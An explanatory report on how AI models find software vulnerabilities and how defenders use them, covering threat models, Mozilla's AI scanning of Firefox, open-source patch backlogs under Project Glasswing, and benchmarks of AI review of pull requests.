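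An earlier set of models had the same weakness when reviewing code. In *DREA* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 was correct about 70% of the time on two kinds of injection flaw, in which an attacker's input ends up running as code. On access-control flaws, the models tested were correct between 0% and 20% of the time. A reviewer can trace a dangerous input through the program, but a missing permission check leaves nothing to trace, so the reviewer has to know that the check should be there.

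An outsider can't change the code without breaking into the maker's systems. *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the engineers who write software some of its first defenders, because they can remove a flaw before attackers can reach it. Operators can change only the settings, but that is often enough to disable a feature.

### Whether attackers and defenders miss the same things

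Attackers and defenders increasingly use the same AI models, or models trained on the same material. Van der Baan (2026) argues in *The Symmetry Problem*, published by the security consultancy NCC Group, that both sides' AI therefore misses the same flaws. Public databases and bug reports contain mostly flaws that are easy to describe and demonstrate, so AI gets good at finding those but stays bad at finding mistakes in an application's own rules. A company that uses AI to defend against AI attackers may feel safe while a human attacker who understands its business exploits a flaw that neither side's AI can detect.

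He is right that these flaws are hard for AI. In Yang, Xu and colleagues' main test, their six agents together missed 69 of the 132 flaws. But he goes too far in claiming that attackers' AI isn't looking for them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, all 124 successful runs broke a rule specific to the application, such as who may report a phone's location, and none triggered the general checks for problems like crashes and leaked secrets.

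Models also differ in which flaws they miss, as Echo's comparison showed for open-source projects. Kim and colleagues' main comparison found 70 distinct flaws that still worked in the newer version of Windows, but more than one model found only 16 of them. Often another model had read the faulty function and reported nothing. A single model can be much more consistent. In *Chai* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 searched the encryption library wolfSSL ten times for mistakes in checking certificates, at about $2 a search. It found one known flaw every time and missed another known flaw every time. A defender would have learned nothing new about the second flaw by running the same search again.

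A flaw that both the defender's and the attacker's models miss does no harm, but it becomes dangerous when the attacker is a human expert or uses a newer model. The defender can prepare for both by using several models and telling them how the application is meant to behave, which the attacker's models have to guess.

### A threat model for one endpoint

The usual way to write this down is a threat model, a description of what a system has to protect, from whom, and where an attacker could get in. It can be short. Suppose that a firm sells accounting software to many companies and runs it for them on its own servers. One endpoint, an address to which other programs can send requests, lets administrators download their company's customer records. The code, simplified, is:

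```
def export_customers(user, company_id):
    if not user.is_admin:
        return refuse()
    return all_customers(company_id)
```

It looks fine, since there is a permission check and it comes before the download. Whether it *is* fine depends on who the administrators are. If they all work for the accounting firm, they may need every company's records. If each customer company has its own administrators, then one of them can type in another company's number and download a competitor's customer list. The code can't settle this, but the firm's developers can settle it in a minute:

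| Question | Entry in the threat model |
|---|---|
| What does it protect? | The names, addresses and debts of each company's customers |
| Who may use it? | Administrators, for their own company only |
| Who might attack it? | Ordinary staff, former administrators, administrators of other companies |
| What can an attacker control? | Everything in the request, including the company number |
| What must the server check? | That the user is currently an administrator of the company in the request |
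| What went wrong before? | Last year a developer hid the download button from ordinary staff but left the address open to them |
| Which settings matter? | The server accepts these requests only from logged-in users |
| How can someone test it? | Log in as an administrator of company 12 and ask for company 13's records. The server should refuse |

A person or an AI model can now compare the code with the fifth entry and see that half of the check is missing. They also know from the entry about last year's mistake to look for similar ones, such as other addresses that rely on a hidden button. The reviewer should also get the code that logs users in and sets `is_admin`, because a former administrator might keep that status until their session ends.

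The last entry can become an automatic test. Zhang and colleagues wrote such tests, which they call probes, for their 13 apps. They listed what each app must guarantee, decided what visible effect a violation would have, and then wrote a program to check for that effect. In the example, the effect is that company 13's records reach somebody from company 12. A probe doesn't depend on how the attacker got in, so it can catch flaws that nobody knew about when the probe was written. The project found 23 previously unreported vulnerabilities.

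The work took about 30 hours per app with help from AI. The researchers were outsiders who had to infer the rules from source code, documentation and trial runs, so developers who already know their app's rules should need less time. The main ongoing work is keeping the rules up to date, because a new feature can make an old rule wrong. A probe that raises no alert shows only that nobody broke the listed rules.

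It isn't clear how much a threat model improves an AI reviewer's recall. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Yang, Xu and colleagues gave their agents the rules, because they were testing whether the agents could find violations without them. The agents' main failure was not knowing the rules, so providing them is at least an obvious thing to try. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) also suggests that guidance helps, reporting that security vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the models and checked their findings.

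An operator can write a threat model without seeing any code. It would record what the operator knows about machines, accounts and features, what an intruder could reach, and whom to ask before switching something off. An open-source project that publishes its rules helps attackers' models as well as its own reviewers, but users need to know most of those rules anyway. The project can keep its list of modules that everyone is afraid to change private.

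### How long attackers take to learn a system

The time attackers need to become familiar with a program used to protect new software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs, including Windows, Firefox and PHP, from roughly the decade before 2008. The median time from a release to the first public disclosure of an exploitable flaw was 110 days.

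Ordinary bugs turn up fastest right after a release, when the easy ones are still there. But in 62% of the releases Clark and colleagues studied, the first vulnerability took longer to appear than the second took after it. They call this the honeymoon effect, and their main explanation is that searchers first have to learn how the system works.

The age of the flaws supports this. Of the first flaws found in each release, 77% also affected earlier versions. If the first flaw found were simply the easiest one, it would usually be in new code, because people would already have found the easy flaws in the old code. Flaws new to a release had a relative honeymoon almost twice as long as inherited ones, which makes sense if searchers already knew the old code.

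Publishing the source code didn't shorten the wait either. The median was 115 days for open-source releases and 98 for closed-source ones, so access to the code evidently didn't guarantee that people understood it.

The evidence has gaps. The study covers only human searchers. It counts public disclosures, so it misses any flaw that an attacker found early and kept secret. A first flaw might also attract more searchers to the program, which would speed up the second discovery even if nobody had become more familiar with the code.

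AI seems to have drastically shortened the learning period. Kim and colleagues tested models with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). With the default disassembler and symbols, GPT-6 Sol typically reported its first flaw in a component after using 8% of the budget. It took about 14% without symbols and about a third without the disassembler, counting only the components where it found something. There was little sign of a honeymoon after that. Over three equal stretches of work, Grok 4.7 found 18, 6 and 1 flaws, and DeepSeek found 10, 7 and 2. Only Kimi K3 found more than half of its flaws in the last stretch.

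Finding a crash is easier than finding an exploitable flaw, so we can't conclude that 110 days have shrunk to one. Models have also been trained on a great deal of text about Windows. The doubling that Yang, Xu and colleagues saw when they revealed a program's name suggests that familiarity still matters for AI, and that models already have it for famous software. Private, unusual code may still have a honeymoon, but a maker can't count on it lasting months.

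### Code that its owners don't know

All of this assumes the defender knows the code, which is often not true, because programs tend to stay in use after the people who wrote them have left. Clark and colleagues cite an earlier study of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, in which 61% of the original code was still there seven and a half years later. That old code accounted for 62% of the vulnerabilities. If its developers have left and nobody recorded why they wrote it that way, the owners have to figure out how their own program works, as an outsider would.

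Owners may then be afraid to use their greatest advantage, the power to change the code. The makers of Coverity, a tool that searches source code for bugs, described a common attitude among their customers as "if you haven't touched the code in years, don't modify it", even to fix a bug. Good tests reduce this fear because they show whether a repair has broken something. It is best to record what a module is for, and which parts its author distrusts, before the author leaves.

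Makers know even less about code that they took from others. An application may contain hundreds of open-source libraries, and few of its developers will have read any of them. This favours the attacker, who can study zlib once and use the result against every program that contains it. Clark and colleagues concluded that code reuse in general helps attackers, because the more old code a product contains, the less they have to learn. Cable warns in *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?* (2026) that as AI finds more flaws in shared libraries, the applications built on them become more exposed. Defenders also inherit every system they have to protect, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Asymmetry* (2026) points out.

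A maker still knows how its own program uses a library, and this can matter more than knowing the library's internals. A flaw in zlib is urgent for a program that unpacks files uploaded by strangers, and much less so for one that only unpacks files it made itself. The threat model should list each library, the inputs that reach it and the features the program needs. When somebody announces a flaw, the maker can then tell within minutes whether strangers can reach it, and can sometimes turn off the affected feature while waiting for a fix.

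AI-written code creates the same problem in new software. Cable points out that models are writing more of the software that needs defending while they get better at finding its flaws. A company whose developers haven't read the code can still know what it asked for, how it runs the program and what its customers are allowed to do, but only if somebody records these things.

Developers can protect that knowledge by writing the rules before they ask a model for the code, storing their instructions alongside the code, and reading at least the parts that handle permissions and input from strangers. If the model also writes the threat model afterwards, working only from the code, it can't tell an intended rule from a mistake. Given the accounting firm's endpoint, it might well list as a rule that any administrator may download any company's records, and the next reviewer would find that the code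 matches the threat model.

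## Searching the whole codebase before attackers do

In 2026 Mozilla tried to find and fix Firefox's flaws before attackers found them, and it published a good deal about its method and results. Its experience shows what scanning a whole codebase involves and how much of the work comes after the AI finds something.

### The steps of a scan

Mozilla had experimented for several years with having AI models read risky code and report flaws. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, early models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms for this to work on a large scale. A plausible report takes almost no effort to generate, but an engineer needs a long time to refute it. Newer harnesses let the model run the program, so it can test a suspected flaw before anyone has to read a report about it.

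One of the flaws Mozilla fixed makes a good example. A cell in a web page's table can span several rows, and a span of zero has a special meaning: the cell continues to the end of its part of the table. Firefox kept a number for this in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything above 65,535. It had a cap to keep numbers within range, but a span of zero got around the cap. A scan that finds this flaw goes roughly like this:

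1. **Choose targets.** The maker picks files that handle input from strangers, such as the code that lays out tables.
2. **Assign one file or function to each run.** One copy of the model gets the table code, and other copies get other files.
3. **Form a hypothesis.** The model reads the code and suggests that a span of zero might avoid the cap.
4. **Build a test.** It writes a small page that adds more than 65,535 rows below such a cell, and opens the page in Firefox.
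5. **Discard what doesn't reproduce.** If Firefox handles the page correctly, the model tries another idea or the harness drops this one.
6. **Remove duplicates.** The maker checks whether another run, a fuzzer or an outside researcher has already reported the flaw.
7. **Rank.** The maker decides how urgent the flaw is.
8. **Fix.** A developer repairs the code, a colleague reviews the repair, and they run the test again.
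9. **Add a regression test.** The project keeps the page and opens it automatically after later changes, so that nobody can bring the flaw back unnoticed.

Mozilla uses both human judgement and automated signals to choose targets. Its first experiments used Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, to look for ways out of Firefox's sandbox, which fuzzers are bad at finding. Engineers watched the first runs in a terminal and adjusted the instructions. Then they ran many at once on temporary virtual machines, each with its own file.

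Giving each run its own file spreads the search over the program, but the model still needs access to the rest of the code. For example, a 15-year-old flaw in `<legend>`, the HTML element that captions a group of form fields, took a careful combination of rare conditions in distant parts of the browser to trigger.

The core instruction states that this part of the code contains a bug and asks the model to find it and build a test, though nobody knows whether the bug exists. This can lead the model to make one up, which is why the test in step 4 is so important.

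A test for memory errors needs a reliable sign of failure. Mozilla uses AddressSanitizer, which adds checks to a program and reports when the program accesses memory it shouldn't. AddressSanitizer doesn't detect missing permission checks, so finding those requires testing the application's own rules, as the probe for the accounting firm's endpoint did.

Discarding suspected flaws that can't be reproduced also loses some real ones. In one of Mozilla's examples, the flaw existed only briefly while Firefox was copying a list, and the model had to send thousands of certificate hashes to make that moment last long enough. A weaker model might have had the right idea but failed to prove it, so keeping discarded ideas for the next model to test makes sense. Mozilla found that changing models was easy once the surrounding system worked, and that a better model improved the tests and explanations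 as well as the search.

Duplicates are a problem even within a single campaign. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects as part of Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the published totals fell between October and November because many of the company's own reports duplicated one another. Teams can check for duplicates by fixing one flaw and rerunning the tests for similar ones. If the test for another flaw now passes too, both reports probably had the same cause.

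Models are also unreliable at ranking flaws by severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives results for 1,752 open-source findings that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. Human reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, confirmed that 90.6% were real but that only 62.4% were high or critical. If a software maker accepted the model's ratings, more than a third of the findings it treated as most urgent would be less serious than rated or not real at all.

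An attacker can skip most of this list. They don't need to remove duplicates or repair anything, and they may be able to stop searching after finding one good flaw. The maker has some resources an attacker lacks, such as Mozilla's existing fuzzing machinery and its private records of known bugs. But these make the early steps easier, and most of the maker's extra work is in the later ones.

### Firefox in spring 2026

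Mozilla and Anthropic did an initial scan with Opus 4.6, which led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla rated 180 of these high severity, meaning that an attacker could trigger them through a user's normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low.

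Anthropic presents the increase from 22 to 271 as a comparison of its models. Some of the increase surely comes from the better model, but Mozilla had also built its own harness between the two searches, and it gives its improved techniques as much credit as the model. Neither company says how much computing each search used, so we can't separate the two causes.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month throughout 2025. It fixed 60 to 70 in each of February and March 2026, and 423 in April.

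| Source of the bugs fixed in April | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Others ran the pipeline, sorted the reports, tested the fixes and managed the releases. Mozilla warned other teams that they might have to "reprioritize everything else". Mozilla doesn't give the cost in money or hours, but a smaller software company could probably afford the AI much more easily than a hundred developers.

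Mozilla has published 12 of the underlying bug reports, which it normally keeps private for months. They include a 20-year-old flaw in the code for XSLT, a language for transforming documents. Outsiders can see from these reports that the model found serious and difficult bugs, but Mozilla says it chose them somewhat arbitrarily, so they don't show what the other 259 are like.

### Fixing bugs without proving that they are exploitable

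If AddressSanitizer reports that Firefox used memory after releasing it, or read or wrote outside the space it had reserved, Mozilla rates the bug high severity and fixes it. It generally doesn't build an exploit to find out whether an attacker could use the bug. In its advisory for one June update, Mozilla (2026) presumed that some bugs of this kind were exploitable "with enough effort".

Memory errors of this kind often let an attacker overwrite data that the program relies on. But getting from a crash to control of the computer takes a lot of work. The attacker has to put the right data in the right place, even though the operating system randomises memory locations. Success usually gives them control of only a sandboxed Firefox process that handles a single website. They then need a second exploit to escape the sandbox, and the whole chain has to work reliably on a stranger's computer.

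The maker avoids all of that effort by treating the bug as dangerous from the start. Mozilla saves even more effort when it searches for sandbox escapes. The model may assume that an attacker already controls the sandboxed process, and may change Firefox's code to simulate this, as long as the changed code runs only inside the sandbox. Mozilla can therefore find and fix a bug that would be the second link in an attack chain without an exploit for the first link, whereas an attacker needs exploits for both.

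It is also safer to assume that a crash is exploitable. An expert who judges it harmless might be wrong, and the flaw would stay in the browser for someone more skilled to exploit. This assumption means developers fix some bugs that nobody could have exploited. Mozilla accepts this because it prefers to spend the time saved on finding and fixing more vulnerabilities.

AI is reducing the attacker's extra work, though. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* reports that OpenAI's model reproduced 1,724 Linux kernel vulnerabilities and developed 948 working exploits that give an ordinary user more privileges. If each exploit used a different flaw, the model exploited 55% of the vulnerabilities it reproduced. That supports Mozilla's policy, because a crash is now more likely to become a real attack. But the policy now saves the defender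 less effort relative to the attacker than it did when every exploit took an expert weeks.

A project that can't fix everything might still build exploits to decide which flaws to repair first, giving priority to those with a working exploit. Failing to exploit a flaw is a poor reason to drop it, because the next model may succeed.

### Firefox since May

In May, Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's hidden bugs. Later progress is harder to track because neither of its next two quarterly newsletters gives a monthly total. The July issue, Attack & Defense's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026), says only that the work with Mythos had uncovered "hundreds" of vulnerabilities.

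Mozilla has also changed how it counts vulnerabilities. A CVE is a numbered public record of a vulnerability, and Mozilla used to put many internally found bugs under a single one. In Firefox 150, three CVEs covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, report that Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each internally found memory bug it used to group. Comparing the number of CVEs in spring and autumn will therefore show a huge rise even if the number of bugs fell. Mozilla also sped up its releases in September. Its list of advisories (2026) shows new major versions every two weeks in October and November, so each release covers less time.

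The individual releases still contain a lot of fixes. A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, counted 76 vulnerabilities at the end of September. Four weeks later Firefox 159 fixed 167, as Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reports. Each of these is well above what Mozilla fixed in a whole month of 2025. The severity figures for Firefox 159, from the Japanese site Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), are remarkably close to those for the flaws that Mythos Preview found in spring:

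| Rating | Mythos Preview's finds in Firefox 150 | All fixes in Firefox 159 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 (66%) | 108 (65%) |
| Moderate | 80 (30%) | 52 (31%) |
| Low | 11 (4%) | 7 (4%) |

Mozilla gives high ratings to memory errors because of how they crash, so the ratings don't show whether the remaining flaws are getting harder to find or use. Otherwise, we might expect a smaller share of high ratings by October if the scans had removed most of the serious flaws.

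In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously undisclosed vulnerabilities in Firefox. Some may be in code that Mozilla wrote after the spring campaign, but probably not all. Mozilla could check how many of the 81 it had already found itself. A large overlap would suggest that few flaws remain, as with the marked fish, but people outside Mozilla can't tell how many are left without that figure.

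### When projects find flaws faster than they fix them

Firefox has paid staff who could drop other work to fix bugs. Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, and scans by outsiders have left them with a large backlog of bug reports.

Glasswing's roughly 50 partners, which include large software makers, found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic didn't say how many of these the partners had fixed. It has published much more about the open-source projects that it scans itself. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for 22 May, and the dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

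| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, while the backlog tripled. A simple queue calculation explains how both can happen. If reports arrive at a steady rate and maintainers fix flaws at a slower steady rate, then

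new backlog = old backlog + (reports per week − fixes per week) × weeks

Over the roughly 23.4 weeks between the two dates, Anthropic's total rose by about 149 reports a week and the number of patches by about 23, so the backlog grew by about 126 a week. That added nearly 3,000 flaws to the original 1,499.

At 23 fixes a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. If the reports kept coming, maintainers would have to work about six and a half times as fast to stop the backlog growing. At twice their current speed, it would still grow by more than 100 flaws a week. A better search tool won't help these projects until they can fix more flaws.

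The backlog is probably somewhat less serious than it appears. Some maintainers fix flaws quietly, so Anthropic may not notice every patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check, at some maintainers' request, so a few will be false alarms. Some real flaws are in code that attackers can hardly reach, and maintainers may reasonably leave them alone. The backlog is spread over 680 projects, some of which will clear their share quickly while others never will.

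Another explanation, which Anthropic gave in May, was that many reports were still within the 90 days that finders usually allow before they publish a flaw. That no longer explains much, because by November the 90 days had passed for everything reported by 22 May, and the total number of patches was still only about two-fifths of the number of flaws reported by then. Anthropic also admitted that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down, since a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

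An even longer queue forms before findings reach the maintainers. By November Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are crashes or suspected flaws that a person may not have checked. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2%, including duplicates and flaws that maintainers won't fix. Around 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed nor directly reported. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits the whole process.

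Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details behind them. Anthropic's dashboard now includes a ledger of digital fingerprints, so when Anthropic publishes a flaw, anyone can check that it hasn't changed the description since recording the fingerprint. This makes it hard to invent findings afterwards, but it doesn't let outsiders assess the thousands still secret. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined the published entries and found some mismatches in the totals.

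Most of the other figures on these campaigns also come from organisations that took part in them or sell the AI. These organisations have much more reason to count finds generously than to estimate how many flaws they missed.

A flaw in a backlog existed before anyone reported it, and the report doesn't by itself make it easier for an attacker to find. The danger is that others have similar tools. VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them, presumably because somebody else had found them or the maintainers had noticed them. Those flaws were fixed, but an attacker who finds a flaw won't report it to the maintainer.

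Companies that scan their own code seem to avoid much of this delay. Anthropic reported that customers of its Claude Security tool had patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It attributes the faster pace largely to these companies fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and on coordination with whoever found the flaw. Firefox is open source too, but Mozilla made 423 fixes in April, close to the 532 patches Anthropic counted across hundreds of projects in more than five months.

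A software maker can avoid a backlog by searching for flaws only as fast as it can fix them. It can scan the most exposed files first and fix what it finds before moving to the next batch. If many findings have the same cause, one larger change may remove them all, as when Mozilla changed Firefox's design to block a family of sandbox escapes. Outsiders can help by sending a proposed fix with each report. OpenAI did this for the 81 Firefox flaws it reported, although Mozilla still had to check that the fixes were correct and broke nothing else.

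Operators can't take part in most of this work, but they have to install the patches it produces. One Palo Alto Networks release in spring contained more than five times as many patches as usual. An operator choosing between two open-source programs might look at how quickly each project fixes reported flaws, since a program with many published fixes may be better maintained than one with hardly any.

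### Google's figures for the whole industry

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, covers public vulnerability records in general, not one company's campaign. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that it found disclosures had more than doubled, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Some of that rise may come from changes in record-keeping. Software makers don't have to publish CVEs for flaws they find themselves, so a maker that starts giving every bug its own record will raise the total even if it finds no more bugs than before.

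Google also compared flaws that AI had probably found with the rest. According to Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, 50% of the AI-found flaws let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 58% of the AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the others. The AI-found flaws were therefore less likely to be rated low, but no more likely to be rated above medium, which accounts for the remaining 3% or so of each group.

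Google thinks this pattern largely reflects where researchers send their agents, which is to critical infrastructure more than to software in general, so it doesn't show that AI is naturally better at finding serious flaws. Google also says public records miss many of the flaws AI finds, and those could be quite different.

Attackers exploited more vulnerabilities over the same period, averaging 18 a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, though there were 22 in August. Google suggests that most of the growth came from attackers quickly turning published flaws into exploits, possibly with AI that compares the old and new versions of a program. For example, one group of attackers was using a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its publication, and five more groups followed within a week. An AI agent from Hacktron AI had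 found the flaw by itself.

CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* describes a VulnCheck analysis in which AI-found flaws were no more or less likely than others to be exploited during the first half of 2026. Google counted 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August, roughly two for every thousand disclosed. Attackers will probably never exploit most of the flaws in the open-source backlog, but maintainers can't reliably predict which ones are safe to leave unfixed.

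## Reviewing each change before it is merged

A software maker that scans old code finds flaws after they have shipped, so it has to fix each one, release an update and wait for users to install it. If a reviewer catches the same flaw in a pull request, the author changes a few lines and no user runs the flawed version. Mozilla has had success with scanning, and it also plans to scan patches as they land.

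### How much less there is to read

From 2023 to 2025, DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automatic systems that find and repair flaws in open-source programs. Some tasks covered a whole program and others a single change. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the organisers hid flaws in changes of 163 to 1,407 lines. The shortest change was in Commons Compress, a Java library of 76,000 lines, so a reviewer had to read about one line in 470. The longest was in libavif, an image library of 44,000 lines, so a reviewer had to read one line in 31.

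Real changes are of similar size. The median flaw-introducing change that Yang and colleagues collected has 173 changed lines in four files, or about one line in 5,800 of a million-line program. A reviewer also has to read some of the surrounding code, so reviewing only the change saves less reading than these ratios imply.

Flaws in new code are easy to remove, because nobody depends on the code yet and the author still remembers what it is for. That is a better reason to concentrate on new code than its danger, since it isn't clear that new code has more vulnerabilities per line. In the OpenBSD study that Clark and colleagues cite, old code had vulnerabilities almost exactly in proportion to its size, so newer code did too. The newer code may really have had more than that, because people had had less time to search it.

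Flaws that lasted a long time weren't always hard to see when they were introduced. Yang and colleagues found no clear link between how long a flaw had lasted and whether AI models could find it in the change that introduced it, although they didn't separate the effect of age from that of differences between projects.

The benefit of change review grows over time. In the earlier example, a project gains 20 new flaws a year and an annual scan removes half of all its flaws, so 20 remain after each scan. If change review stops 75% of the new flaws, five a year get in, and the number left after each scan gradually falls to five. To get the same result without change review, the maker would have to raise the scan's recall from 50% to 80%.

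### One change, step by step

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*, describe a flaw they found in an automation platform whose name they withhold. The platform runs AI agents that can pause and wait for a person's decision. A pull request added a way to resume a paused run by sending its identifier. A careful review of that change would go like this:

1. Read the diff and list what is new. Here it is an address that accepts a run identifier from whoever sends the request.
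2. Compare the code with its stated purpose. The feature lets people resume runs, which presumably means runs in their own projects, so something has to enforce that.
3. Follow the callers and the trust boundaries. The identifier comes from outside. The program checks that the user may access the project named in the web address, but then passes the identifier to a file that the pull request doesn't touch. The code there looks up the run by its identifier alone.
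4. Write a diagnosis that states what the attacker controls, which check is missing and what the attacker gains. A member of one project who has obtained the identifier of another project's run can read its saved conversation and make the decision the agent was waiting for.
5. Test the diagnosis. Pause a run in one project, then try to resume it as a member of another. Chen and colleagues did this, and it worked.
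6. Decide whether to merge. This change should wait until the lookup also checks the project, and the test should stay in the project's test suite.

Step 3 is easier if the maker has written in a threat model that runs belong to projects. The flaw is much like the one in the accounting firm's endpoint, except that half the evidence is in a file outside the diff.

Step 4 matters because a reviewer can block a bad change for the wrong reason. CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial AI reviewer, blocked this pull request, but because of an unrelated problem with how the program displays secrets. An author who fixed only that problem would have left the actual flaw in place.

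CodeRabbit blocked 24 of 31 flawed changes but correctly identified the flaw in only 16, so it blocked at least eight without identifying what was wrong. PRGuard, Chen and colleagues' own reviewer, blocked 22 and correctly identified the flaw in 22 when running on a DeepSeek model. The comparison somewhat favours PRGuard, because another version of it had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws.

### What SecPRBench measured

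Yang and colleagues built SecPRBench, the October 2026 test whose recall figures appeared earlier, to measure this kind of diagnosis on real changes. They started with more than 7,000 records of security problems in nine projects: curl, FFmpeg, Firefox, FreeType, OpenSSL, Redis, SQLite, Wasmtime and V8. From these they selected 265 flaws that developers had fixed between January 2025 and June 2026, and traced each one to the change that introduced it. Most earlier tests made a flawed change by undoing all or part of a later repair, which makes the faulty lines easy to find because real changes also contain many edits unrelated to the flaw.

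It is easy to blame the wrong change for a flaw, so the researchers checked their tracing. Where they could, they ran the same triggering input on the program before the change, after the change and after the repair, and required the failure to appear only in the second version. Mechanical checks, mostly of this kind, were passed in 217 cases. People judged the other 48, including flaws that depend on timing.

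Seven of the 265 changes were attempted repairs that left the flaw in place. In one, an SQLite developer added a size check but used 30 bytes for a header where the code needed 46. Security fixes need as careful a review as any other change.

Each model received the diff, the author's description of the change and the full source code, but had no internet access or project history. To get credit, it had to explain what triggers the flaw, which operation becomes unsafe and which rule the code breaks. Claude Opus 5.5 graded the answers. For each flaw, it wrote three to six conditions that separate the flaw from similar ones, compared the model's report with those conditions, and then confirmed that the code had the problem.

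An AI judge's verdicts also need checking, especially when the judge is one of the models being tested, as Opus was. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict as Opus on 96.9% of the reports with findings. The researchers checked 25 of the disagreements by hand and sided with Opus in 21. They also checked 25 of the agreements and agreed with both judges every time. Switching the judge to Sonnet changed only seven of Opus's own results, four in Opus's favour and three against.

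| Model | Recall | AI cost per review | Minutes | Findings per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| GLM 5.3 | 74.7% | $4.99 | 20.8 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.2% | $0.83 | 5.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | $0.74 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
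| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 | 2.2 |

The differences among the top four are small enough to be due to chance, so price and speed are better reasons to choose between them. Opus costs about an eleventh as much as GLM and finishes in under two minutes, short enough for an author to wait. GPT-6 Luna still finds more than half of the flaws for two cents, so even a volunteer project could afford to run it on every pull request.

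These figures may slightly overstate the models' ability. Every flaw was public by mid-2026, and the training data of Opus and Grok runs through June of that year, so either model could have been trained on descriptions of any of them. For five models, the researchers could compare results on flaws fixed before and after the end of training. Four did worse on the later flaws, but none of the differences was statistically clear. All nine projects are written mainly in C, C++ or Rust, so results for a web application in another language will probably differ.

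### The right file and the wrong mechanism

In 68% of the cases where a model missed the flaw, it reported a problem in a file containing the flaw but described a different mechanism. In about 22% it reported nothing, and in about 9% it reported only problems in other files.

For example, a nine-line change to curl, a program for transferring data, left a request pointing to text in memory that belongs to a connection. Once curl frees the connection, the request points to memory that may hold something else. All eight models flagged a problem in that file, but four classified it as a failure to free the memory, which is nearly the opposite mistake, and the three GPT models classified it as a logic bug. A developer relying on those first four reports might add code to free the memory, which wouldn't help.

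A warning that misdiagnoses a flaw still has some value because it makes a person look at the right file. Whether they find the flaw depends on how well they know the code. Someone who only wants to clear the warning may fix the problem it wrongly describes and merge the change with the real flaw still in it.

Recall also depended on how many files were needed to understand the flaw. The models found the flaw in 69.6% of reviews when one file was enough, but in only 38.5% when it took five or more. The general difficulty of large changes doesn't account for the drop, because recall still fell from 59.0% to 38.6% among changes that touched at least six files.

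Sometimes the file that reveals a bug isn't in the diff. Wasmtime runs programs in a format called WebAssembly, which keeps some data in numbered tables. One change to Wasmtime altered the kind of table number a function takes, but unchanged code elsewhere still passed the old kind. The two numbers differ for some tables, so the function could use the wrong table. Each piece of code looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer has to find the caller to see the mismatch.

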